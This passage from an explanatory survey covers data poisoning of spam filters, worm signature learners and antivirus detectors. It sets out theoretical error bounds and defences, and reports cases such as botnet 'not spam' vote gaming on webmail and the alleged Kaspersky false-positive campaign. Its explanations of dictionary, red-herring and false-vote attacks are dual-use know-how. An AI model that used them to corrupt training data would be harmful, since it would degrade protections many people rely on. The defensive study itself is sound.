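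A classifier can halve this error by flipping a coin for each voucher and receipt. This example contradicts Kearns and Li's statement that their results also held for classifiers that flip coins. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that randomised classifiers can bring the error as close as desired to half of β/(1 − β) with a reasonable number of samples. Earlier researchers had proved that no learner can do better. An attacker who sees the whole training set and chooses which 1 percent of it to replace can do more damage. The lowest error that can be guaranteed is then about 2 percent for deterministic classifiers and 1.5 percent for randomised ones that must work on any kind of data.

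Random mistakes are far less harmful than deliberate ones. If a careless user sometimes presses the wrong button, conjunctions can still be learned even when nearly 50 percent of the labels are wrong.

### Why SpamBayes lost so much more

When 1 percent of the training data is contaminated, the lowest error rate that any learner can guarantee with a deterministic classifier is about 1 percent. A dictionary attack of that size made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of ham, so the contamination share alone doesn't explain the loss. SpamBayes scores each word separately and never checks how many of its training messages the resulting filter misclassifies.

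In theory, a learner that checks its classifier against the training samples can give a much better guarantee. Kearns and Li proved that if the attacker's share of the training data is less than a quarter of the tolerable error, the learner can stay within that error by finding a classifier that disagrees with few of the samples. For 1 percent contamination, this keeps the error to about 4 percent.

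A real filter might not achieve 4 percent, because the result assumes that the clean training mail is a random sample of the mail to come, that the learner has enough of it, and that some available classifier labels all clean mail correctly. Finding a classifier with few disagreements can also take too long. For conjunctions, an efficient algorithm that came close to the optimum would also improve on the best approximation then known for set cover, a hard computational problem.

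The comparison is also imperfect because the attacks differ. The 101 dictionary messages made up 1 percent of all training mail but 2 percent of the spam pool, and their labels were correct. The attacker in the proof needs false labels in both pools. The limit therefore does not apply to a delusive adversary, who supplies correctly labeled data.

### Learning from one class, or from small samples

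The limit on contamination is much stricter when a learner uses samples from only one class, as a basic conjunction learner does. For conjunctions chosen from n tokens, Kearns and Li proved that the contaminated share must be below the tolerable error divided by n − 1. With 401 tokens and a tolerable error of 10 percent, it must be below 0.025 percent, or one flow in 4,000.

For example, a worm might need only one of the tokens but usually carry all of them, with an occasional copy leaving out one of the others. The attacker adds harmless flows, misfiled as worms, that leave out the necessary token equally often. Every token is then missing at the same low rate, so the learner cannot tell which one matters. A filter that requires all the tokens misses some worms, while one that requires none blocks all traffic.

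Kearns and Li also described a general way to make a learner tolerate more contamination. The method trains the learner on many small samples, some of which will by chance contain no poison, and keeps the classifier that disagrees least with a larger, possibly contaminated sample. With 100 messages per sample and 1 percent poison, about 37 percent of the samples are clean. The method helps only if the learner can produce an accurate classifier from so few messages.

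### Mistakes that any signature learner can be forced to make

Venkataraman and colleagues studied how worm signatures are learned when every label is correct. The learner classifies each flow, receives its label and updates its signature before the next flow arrives. The worm needs n tokens. The attacker has created look-alikes for each one, so the learner has r equally plausible candidates per token and r^n possible signatures.

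Suppose a worm has five real tokens (n = 5) and there are 400 candidates for each (r = 400). The attacker can send a flow that contains all the candidates for four of the tokens and half of the candidates for the fifth. The flow is a worm if that half includes the real token and harmless if it doesn't, so the learner may be wrong whether it blocks the flow or lets it through. An attacker who can predict the learner's decisions can therefore make it wrong every time, for some choice of the real tokens. Each mistake eliminates only half of the candidates for one token.

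The resulting limits depend on which mistakes the learner may make:

| Learner | Minimum that an attacker can force | With n = 5 and r = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic learner | n·log₂ r mistakes | About 43 |
| Any randomised learner | ½·n·log₂ r mistakes on average | About 22 |
| One that may not produce false positives | n(r − 1) missed worms | 1,995 |
| One that may not miss a worm | r^n − 1 false positives | About 10 trillion (10^13) |

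A learner that must not miss any worms fares worst. The attacker sends flows that each contain one candidate for every token. The learner has to block them all, since any of them could be the worm, and finding out that one was harmless rules out only one of the 10 trillion combinations. Allowing the learner to miss a single worm lowers the limit to about 3.2 million false positives, because it learns far more from one worm sample than from a harmless flow.

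If the learner must never block anything harmless, it has to require every candidate that might be necessary, which leaves it open to the dropped red herring attack. For a worm with one necessary token and 400 look-alikes, the formula gives 400 missed worms, the same number that Newsome and colleagues calculated for 400 false features. Their attack therefore works on any learner that must avoid all false positives, not just Polygraph's conjunction learner.

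In the worm model described earlier, 43 missed samples in a row correspond to about 42,000 infected machines out of a million, and 1,995 correspond to about 864,000.

### An algorithm that comes close to the limit

A learner that may make both kinds of mistake can use Winnow, an algorithm that Nick Littlestone published in 1988. In the example there are 2,000 candidate tokens, and each starts with a weight of 1. Winnow adds up the weights of the candidates that are missing from a flow and blocks the flow if the total is below a threshold, such as 1,000. It changes the weights only after a mistake:

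- After letting a worm through, it sets the weights of the tokens missing from that worm to zero, since the worm evidently didn't need them.
- After blocking a harmless flow, it doubles the weights of the missing tokens, since at least one of them must be necessary.

Leaving out one false token doesn't get the worm past Winnow here, because the worm's total is then 1, far below the threshold. Venkataraman and colleagues give Winnow's maximum number of mistakes as n(log r + log n), which is about 55 in the example, ignoring constant factors. This is close to the minimum of 43 for any deterministic learner.

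The number of mistakes is finite because the worm's necessary tokens never change and the learner gets the correct label after every mistake. By contrast, the correlated outlier attack could mislead Polygraph's Bayes learner indefinitely, even with correct labels. That attack can't do the same to Winnow if no harmless flow contains all the necessary tokens. But a real worm detector would get the correct label after a mistake only when the worm reached a monitored machine or somebody reported a false positive.

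### When worms have little in common with normal traffic

Many of the false positives in these proofs are flows that nobody but the attacker would send, so blocking them does no harm. Venkataraman and colleagues therefore also considered an easier task, where the learner only has to classify worms and regularly occurring normal traffic correctly. The limit then depends on d, the fraction of the worm's necessary tokens that occur together in normal traffic. For deterministic learners that classify flows by adding up token weights, it is log r divided by log(1/d):

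| Necessary tokens that occur together in normal traffic | Mistakes an attacker can force, with r = 400 |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | About 4 |
| 2 of 5 | About 7 |
| 3 of 5 | About 12 |
| 4 of 5 | About 27 |

For randomised learners, the minimum is a quarter of these numbers. The minimums allow a learner to do well but don't guarantee it. Venkataraman and colleagues concluded that learning from byte patterns may work for exploits that overlap little with normal traffic, if few or no labels are wrong.

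### Correct poison aimed at one message

The proofs about learning signatures allow the attacker to choose everything the learner sees, but a spam filter usually also trains on a lot of mail the attacker didn't write. Researchers have since studied what a delusive adversary can do by adding correctly labelled samples to clean data.

The filter that looks only at the percentage of advert words shows how such an attack can work. In its training data, ham has at most 10 percent advert words and spam has at least 21 percent. Suppose the true boundary is 16 percent, and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the two groups, at 15.5 percent. A colleague's message with 15 percent gets through. An attacker who wants to block it sends one real advert with 16.1 percent, which the recipient correctly marks as spam. The threshold falls to 13.05 percent, and the filter blocks the colleague's message.

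In *Robust Learning under Clean-Label Attack* (2021), Blum, Hanneke, Qian and Shao studied an attacker who chooses one item in advance and can add any number of correctly labelled samples to get that item misclassified. Edelman and Goel summarise the consequences for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026). Even with only two features, no learner can protect most items from such attacks. If a clear gap separates the classes, a learner can protect most items, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features, and a spam filter may have thousands of features.

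*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) covers the case where the attacker controls only a share η of the training data and even the best available classifier may make mistakes. The lowest achievable error exceeds that classifier's error by an amount proportional to √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifiers are. It is the size of the largest set of items that they can label in every possible way. For a filter that adds up word weights, d is the number of words plus one.

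With 1 percent poison and a VC dimension of only 10, √(dη) is 0.32, so an attack tailored to each item can do much more damage than the roughly 1 percent in Kearns and Li's limit, where the attacker must choose the poison without knowing which message will arrive. The learner has to use randomness, because even a small amount of poison can force a deterministic learner to get nearly every targeted item wrong.

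### Correct poison aimed at accuracy in general

Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, considered an attacker who wants to reduce accuracy on all mail. The attacker sees n clean samples and adds any number of correctly labelled ones, and the learner receives the mixture in random order. The learner's error is measured on new items from the same source as the clean samples. Without an attack, the best learners achieve an error proportional to d/n for any type of classifier with VC dimension d.

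The attacker's additions made every known method of this kind worse than optimal. One method, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, compares all the ways the available classifiers could label the training data and the new item together. An attacker who added as many samples as there were clean ones could raise the algorithm's error to 25 percent, even for a VC dimension of 1.

Other optimal methods train several classifiers on large parts of the data and take a majority vote. The attacker finds kinds of items that happen to be missing from the clean data, and adds a few copies of a sample that steers the classifiers towards misclassifying them. Because each part is so large, most parts contain a copy, and most of the classifiers make the same mistake. If each classifier trains on a third of the data, six copies are enough. This attack does less damage, a factor of about log(n/d).

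Simple error minimisation keeps its usual guarantee, however many correctly labelled samples the attacker adds. A classifier that gets the whole mixture right must also get the clean samples right, so the standard bound for clean data still applies. This bound, proportional to d·log(n/d)/n, limits how bad any such classifier is likely to be. Added samples can still make a classifier worse within that limit. The filter with the halfway threshold makes no errors on its training data, yet one added advert made it block more legitimate mail.

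This helps to explain the SpamBayes result. The dictionary messages really were spam, and the ham came from people other than the attacker, as the model requires. If some filter could classify both the ordinary mail and the dictionary messages correctly, a learner that searched for such a filter would keep its guarantee, but SpamBayes doesn't search for one.

For filters that use many words, however, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. The linear classifier that Koh and colleagues attacked used more words than it had training emails, so its VC dimension was larger than its training set. The explicit bound in Larsen and colleagues' proof is about 72 percent at 95 percent confidence, even with 10,000 messages and a VC dimension of only 10.

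### Whether a better learner could avoid the damage

Larsen and colleagues left open whether some learner could match the clean rate of d/n despite the additions. Mehrotra answered this in August 2026 in *Optimal Rates for Learning with Monotone Adversaries*. According to Johny's *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026), for every VC dimension of 2 or more there are types of classifier for which no learner, even a randomized one, can avoid the logarithmic factor. With 10,000 clean samples and a VC dimension of 10, that factor is about 8, ignoring constants.

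The worst case requires a well-informed attacker and a number of additions that grows rapidly with the clean data. Larsen and colleagues proved that the one-inclusion graph algorithm has an error of at most d/(n + 1) if the attacker has to write the additions without seeing the clean samples. A spammer who can't read the victim's mail is closer to this weaker attacker.

Adding correctly labelled samples does no harm to some types of classifier. Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if more correctly labelled samples can only shrink the set of items it gets wrong. In the advert-word example, a learner could set its threshold at the lowest percentage found in any spam message. The threshold would start at 21 percent, and the attacker's advert would move it to 16.1 percent, closer to the true boundary of 16, whereas the same advert made the halfway learner worse.

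The conjunction learner is also insertion-stable, because another genuine worm sample can only remove tokens that the worm doesn't need. Johny's bound on its average error is (21d + 34)/n, where d is the number of available tokens and n is the number of clean samples. With 400 tokens, about 84,000 clean samples would keep the average error below 10 percent.

The dropped red herring attack still defeats this learner because the bound, like Hamsa's, requires clean samples from the same source as the items that the classifier will later label. This assumption is more realistic for legitimate mail, because the victim's correspondents don't change what they write to suit the attacker.

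### Learners that may decline to answer

A learner can also defend against contaminated data by abstaining, much as SpamBayes does when it labels a message unsure. Edelman and Goel studied a sequence of T items, most from an ordinary source and some from an attacker. After each item, the learner receives the correct label but not the item's source. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only if the item came from the ordinary source, so the learner can abstain without penalty on any attacker's items it recognises.

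Earlier work had shown that a learner that knows how often each kind of genuine item occurs can keep its total errors roughly proportional to d²·log T, where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of items. Edelman and Goel proved that without this knowledge, total errors can be at least proportional to √T, even when d is 1. For a million items, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. The two bounds have different constant factors, but the gap between them keeps growing as T increases.

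The proof divides the items into about √T blocks of √T items each. Each block contains about √T kinds of item, one of which is malicious, and the learner can't tell which until it appears. Only one block is genuine, and the attacker writes the others to look just like it. Abstaining on an item counts as an error if the item is genuine, which has about a 1 in √T chance. If the learner guesses "harmless", its chance of being wrong is of the same order. Over T items, either choice produces on the order of √T errors.

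For classifiers that separate two features with a straight line, Edelman and Goel found a learner whose error total over T items is proportional to T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. When T is a million, T^(2/3) is 10,000. Learners that must always answer can't protect most items of this kind from targeted attacks, but the two results are compatible because they count errors differently. An attacker may need only one genuine item to be misclassified, but causing that error can take many inserted items, and a learner that handles the inserted items correctly still has a low total.

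Few spam filters meet the conditions for these guarantees, because recipients don't label every message. The "unsure" verdict alone doesn't provide the same protection, because a dictionary attack can make a filter mark large amounts of genuine mail as "unsure".

### Bounds for a given outlier filter

Other proofs concern a particular defence. Hamsa's limit on missed worms was an early example. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang looked for an upper bound on the damage when a defender discards outliers and then trains a classifier to minimise loss on the remaining data.

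The defender picks any reference classifier and calculates two numbers: its average loss on the clean data, and its highest possible loss on any sample that the outlier filter would accept. If ε is the number of poison samples per clean sample, then:

clean loss after training ≤ clean loss of the reference + ε · highest loss on an acceptable sample

Suppose the reference classifier has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any acceptable sample, and ε is 3 percent. Whatever poison the attacker chooses, the reference's total loss is then at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2, or 0.11 per clean sample. Training selects the classifier with the lowest total loss, so the trained classifier's total is no higher. The poison's contribution to that total can't be negative, so the trained classifier's average loss on clean data is also at most 0.11. The defender can search for the reference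 that gives the lowest bound.

This calculation requires a fixed outlier filter. If the defender estimates the centre of each class from contaminated data, the attacker can shift the limits of what the filter accepts. The bound is also a poor guide to new mail unless the training set is large enough to be representative, and it assumes that discarding unusual clean samples does little harm.

The results differed greatly between datasets. Two sets of images were resilient even with only a simple outlier filter. But on film reviews, Steinhardt and colleagues found an attack that raised the error from 12 to 23 percent with 3 percent poisoned data. An upper bound on the damage can't be lower than the damage from a known attack, so no valid bound could have guaranteed this classifier much protection.

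### Voting among separate parts of the data

Another kind of guarantee holds regardless of what the poison looks like. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021) proposed dividing the training data into separate groups, training a classifier on each and letting them vote. A message's group depends only on its own content, so each inserted message leaves the others in place and can change at most one vote.

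Suppose 101 spam filters vote on an email, with 80 for ham and 21 for spam. An attacker who adds 29 messages to the training data can change at most 29 votes, which leaves ham ahead by 51 to 50. So 29 added messages can't change the verdict, whatever they contain and however they are labelled, but 30 might. The guarantee also covers focused attacks, which RONI couldn't detect, and it doesn't require trusted mail. The guarantee is only that the attack won't change the verdict, which may have been wrong without the attack.

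The groups must be separate. In the methods that Larsen and colleagues defeated, each classifier trained on a large part of the data, so a few copies of one sample could reach most of them. With separate groups, attackers have to insert a separate message for every vote they want to change. A spammer could reword messages until they landed in the desired groups, but the count already allows for that.

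The number of groups limits the protection. With 101 groups, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed against only 50 inserted messages, about half the 101 used in the dictionary attack. Guaranteeing a verdict against all 101 would require at least 203 groups, and with exactly 203, every filter would have to give the same verdict. If a training set of about 10,000 messages were split into 203 groups, each filter would have about 50 to learn from.

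## Reports of poisoning from filters in use

Spammers have tried to corrupt the training of large email filters, and the clearest reports describe a simpler method than most of the experiments used. Webmail providers let users mark messages as spam or "not spam", and their filters learn from these votes. A spammer who controls enough accounts can label spam as legitimate directly, without writing messages that mislead the filter or a recipient.

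### False "not spam" votes

*Spam or ham?* (2011), by Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, studied vote gaming attacks using four months of votes from a large webmail provider. In these attacks, spammers used bots to control large collections of compromised webmail accounts. The bots sent spam from the accounts and voted "not spam" on the spam that arrived in them. According to the paper, these votes caused filters to treat spam as legitimate, so the addresses it came from could keep sending for longer. Ramachandran's thesis, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), estimated that botnets (networks of compromised computers) sent more than 90 percent of all spam at the time.

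The researchers developed a clustering method to find such accounts, and it identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. They reported that it was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which looked for bots that send spam. At that false positive rate, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. The 1.1 million figure is evidence that the attack was common, but it doesn't measure how much additional spam reached users. Because the researchers were presenting their own detection method, they had some interest in showing that the problem was serious.

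Google has reported the same kind of attack on Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. There were at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein didn't report whether any of them made the filter worse. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research, so the account is first-hand but comes from someone with a professional interest in the filter's reputation.

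The SpamBayes formula shows why spammers might fake votes, although Gmail's filter works differently. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a spammer's web address occurs in 100 of the spam messages and no ham. The address scores 0.995, which is strong evidence of spam. If the spammer's accounts get 50 of those 100 messages relabelled as ham, the score falls to about 0.51, and SpamBayes ignores the address. This relabelling affects only 0.5 percent of the training mail and doesn't require any change to the advert's text.

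Newsome and colleagues didn't study false votes in 2006. Their attacker had to fool the initial classifier to get false labels, whereas an attacker who casts false votes becomes part of that classifier. False votes also make the pseudospam attack on SpamBayes more plausible. When one filter learns from millions of accounts, the spammer doesn't need the victims to let pseudospam into the training data as ham, because accounts the spammer controls can supply the labels.

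### Limiting the influence of voters

Bursztein recommended three safeguards against skewed training data. The first is to prevent a small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large share of the data, either by capping the number of examples per user or by giving each further report from a user less weight. For example, if an account's first report counts as 1, its second as 1/2, its third as 1/3 and so on, 100 reports from one account have a total weight of about 5.2, compared with 100 if each came from a different account.

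This raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, but attackers can buy them. Bursztein wrote that limits on each account and address had become a major reason for an active black market in both. A spammer with a million compromised accounts could cast a million votes at full weight by using each account once. A provider would then have to recognise that the accounts were acting together, which is the problem Ramachandran and colleagues tried to solve.

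The second safeguard is to compare each newly trained classifier with the previous one, for instance by running both on the same traffic without letting the new one affect any mail. The third is a "golden dataset" of selected attacks and normal content that a classifier must label accurately before it goes into use. This check needs far less computation than RONI because it tests each classifier only once, but like RONI it can miss targeted attacks.

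These were recommendations to other developers, and Bursztein didn't say which ones Gmail followed. In 2018, Gmail's filter combined a system that tracked senders' reputations, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and "a few other secret techniques". An attacker who skewed one of these components would still have to get past the others, unless they all learned from the same false votes.

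Attackers can also use votes against legitimate content. Bursztein called this feedback weaponization and reported that attackers used it against competitors, for revenge and to cover their tracks. The examples came from outside email. In 2017, users of the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking. Other attackers gave innocent people's content fake approval, hoping that Google would punish the owners for cheating. For a spam filter, the equivalent would be to use many accounts to report a competitor's newsletter as spam. This would have the same goal as the focused attack on SpamBayes, but the attacker wouldn't have to guess the newsletter's words. Bursztein advised providers never to penalise anything because of feedback alone, and to check first whether the feedback is authentic.

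### Antivirus companies that copied each other's verdicts

An antivirus company receives labels from other companies as well as from its own analysts. Many of these labels pass through VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many antivirus products and shares the results with security companies. If one product wrongly labels a file as malicious, others may copy the mistake.

In January 2010, Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based antivirus company, publicised an experiment in which, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's software detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous. If a malware detector were trained on data in which any file flagged by ten products was labelled malicious, a single false verdict would have been enough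 to mislabel a harmless file.

Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, did a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files anyway, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web itself had never labelled the files malicious. The increase suggests copying but doesn't prove it. Sharov also noted that programs nobody has seen before often cause false positives, so some products may have made the same mistake independently.

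In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious allegation by two former employees of Kaspersky Lab. They said that the company had spent more than a decade secretly tricking competitors' products into classifying harmless files as malicious, according to *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the version of the story that iTnews published. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and some of their products deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The former employees said that the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying its software. According to Dark Reading's summary of the Reuters story, they said the activity peaked between 2009 and 2013.

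Kaspersky Lab denied the allegation. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015), Eugene Kaspersky called the story a mixture of facts and "pure fiction" and attributed it to disgruntled former employees. When Reuters asked about emails that supposedly supported the allegation, the company replied that they might not be genuine and repeated its denial. Sharov, who had no commercial reason to defend a competitor, also had doubts about the allegation and about why the anonymous sources had come forward then.

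There is better evidence that the attack happened than of who carried it out. ITPro reported in *Kaspersky allegations* that AVG and Microsoft had already noticed a campaign to cause false positives, though neither had named a culprit. Kaspersky Lab said it was also a victim of such a campaign. According to its statement, an unknown source uploaded files to VirusTotal in 2012 that led several companies' products to flag harmless files. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare evidence, but in 2015 Kaspersky Lab still considered it unclear who was responsible.

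An affected company's admission that its own product had made the errors is the strongest evidence of actual damage in any of these cases. The admission also supported the company's defence, but the earlier observations by AVG and Microsoft make it more credible. In the terms used for spam filters and worm detectors, someone put chaff in the suspicious pool, and the result was an availability attack. The public statements don't explain how each product came to give false verdicts. Some companies may have trained a classifier on the files, while others may have written rules from them or copied a verdict.

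As a defence, Sharov proposed that each company check files itself, including against a large collection of known harmless ones. But "we are unable to gather all the clean files in the world," Sharov said, and an attacker can choose or create a file that isn't in the collection. Autograph's blacklist and the corpus checks against allergy attacks were based on the same idea and had the same weakness.

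### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes a later case. In 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had submitted many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had the same text strings and compilation time, and shared 74 to 98 percent of their code. The researchers concluded that an unknown person had made the variants from one real sample using metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code.

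MITRE's original entry adds that several antivirus companies classified the variants as that ransomware, even though most of the variants wouldn't run. It lists poisoning machine-learning models as the last step of the attack. But it gives no measurements of any model before or after the submissions, and its source is listed as "None". The report is based on an investigation by McAfee, which sold products that protect against such attacks.

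The labels were wrong in the sense that a program that can't run can't lock anyone's files. Mislabeling these broken programs would do little harm on its own, since nobody needs them. It could be harmful if a detector trained on them learned to associate ransomware with code patterns that metame produces and then flagged harmless programs with similar patterns, or if the variants made the detector less accurate on working ransomware. The entry doesn't establish that either happened.

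The uploader may not have intended to poison anything. Malware authors routinely test whether scanners recognise their files, and Bursztein described underground services that run these tests for them. Someone testing whether metame could disguise ransomware might have produced the same burst of submissions. That would have been an exploratory attack, although the submitted files could still have ended up in training data.

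Lan, Demetrio and colleagues later showed in the laboratory how labels from such platforms could be manipulated deliberately. They inserted small malicious patterns into harmless Android apps so that antivirus products flagged them. Detectors trained on those verdicts then learned from false labels. The VirusTotal case also involved altered features and labels assigned by others, but it started from real malware.

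### Worm signature learners

Researchers tested the worm detectors Polygraph, Hamsa and LISABETH as prototypes on recorded traffic and simulated worms. These experiments don't show that any organisation relied on such a detector to protect its network.

Valizadeh and van Dijk noted in 2019 that there were no known attacks on signature learners in the wild. This is weak evidence that the attacks were impractical, because a worm author has no reason to add 400 red herrings unless enough of the target networks use a learner that the red herrings would mislead. But an attacker can profit from misleading a single email provider or antivirus company, because each protects so many people.

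### Why successful attacks are hard to see

A provider that stops an attack can describe it publicly with little risk, as Google did. If an attack succeeds unnoticed, the provider has nothing to report, and if it discovers the damage later, publishing the details could embarrass it and help other attackers. Bursztein advised developers to reveal as little as possible about how their systems respond, and to delay even that. Such secrecy is a reasonable defence, but it prevents outsiders from finding out how often poisoning works.

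Large attempts are also easier to notice than small ones. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of spam, and false votes reduce this by 0.2 percentage points each week. If the provider investigates only when a new classifier catches at least 0.5 points less than the previous one, the decline never triggers an investigation, and after 20 weeks the filter catches only 95 percent. A fixed golden dataset could reveal the decline if it contained the kind of spam the filter had started to miss. But spam changes, so the provider has to update the dataset. If it chooses new examples using the same votes, the attacker can influence the test as well as the training.

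Even a provider that notices the decline may not recognise it as an attack, because a filter also misses more spam when it hasn't caught up with the latest wording. Bursztein described a spammer who tried to evade Gmail's filter by exploiting the fact that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments. The spammer filled the first, invisible one with the names of reputable websites. If recipients marked the messages as spam, a filter that learned from the hidden text could begin to associate those websites with spam, and the spammer would have poisoned it unintentionally. A provider could look for the cause of the decline by training a second classifier without the suspect messages or votes and comparing the two, but it would first have to know which ones to suspect.
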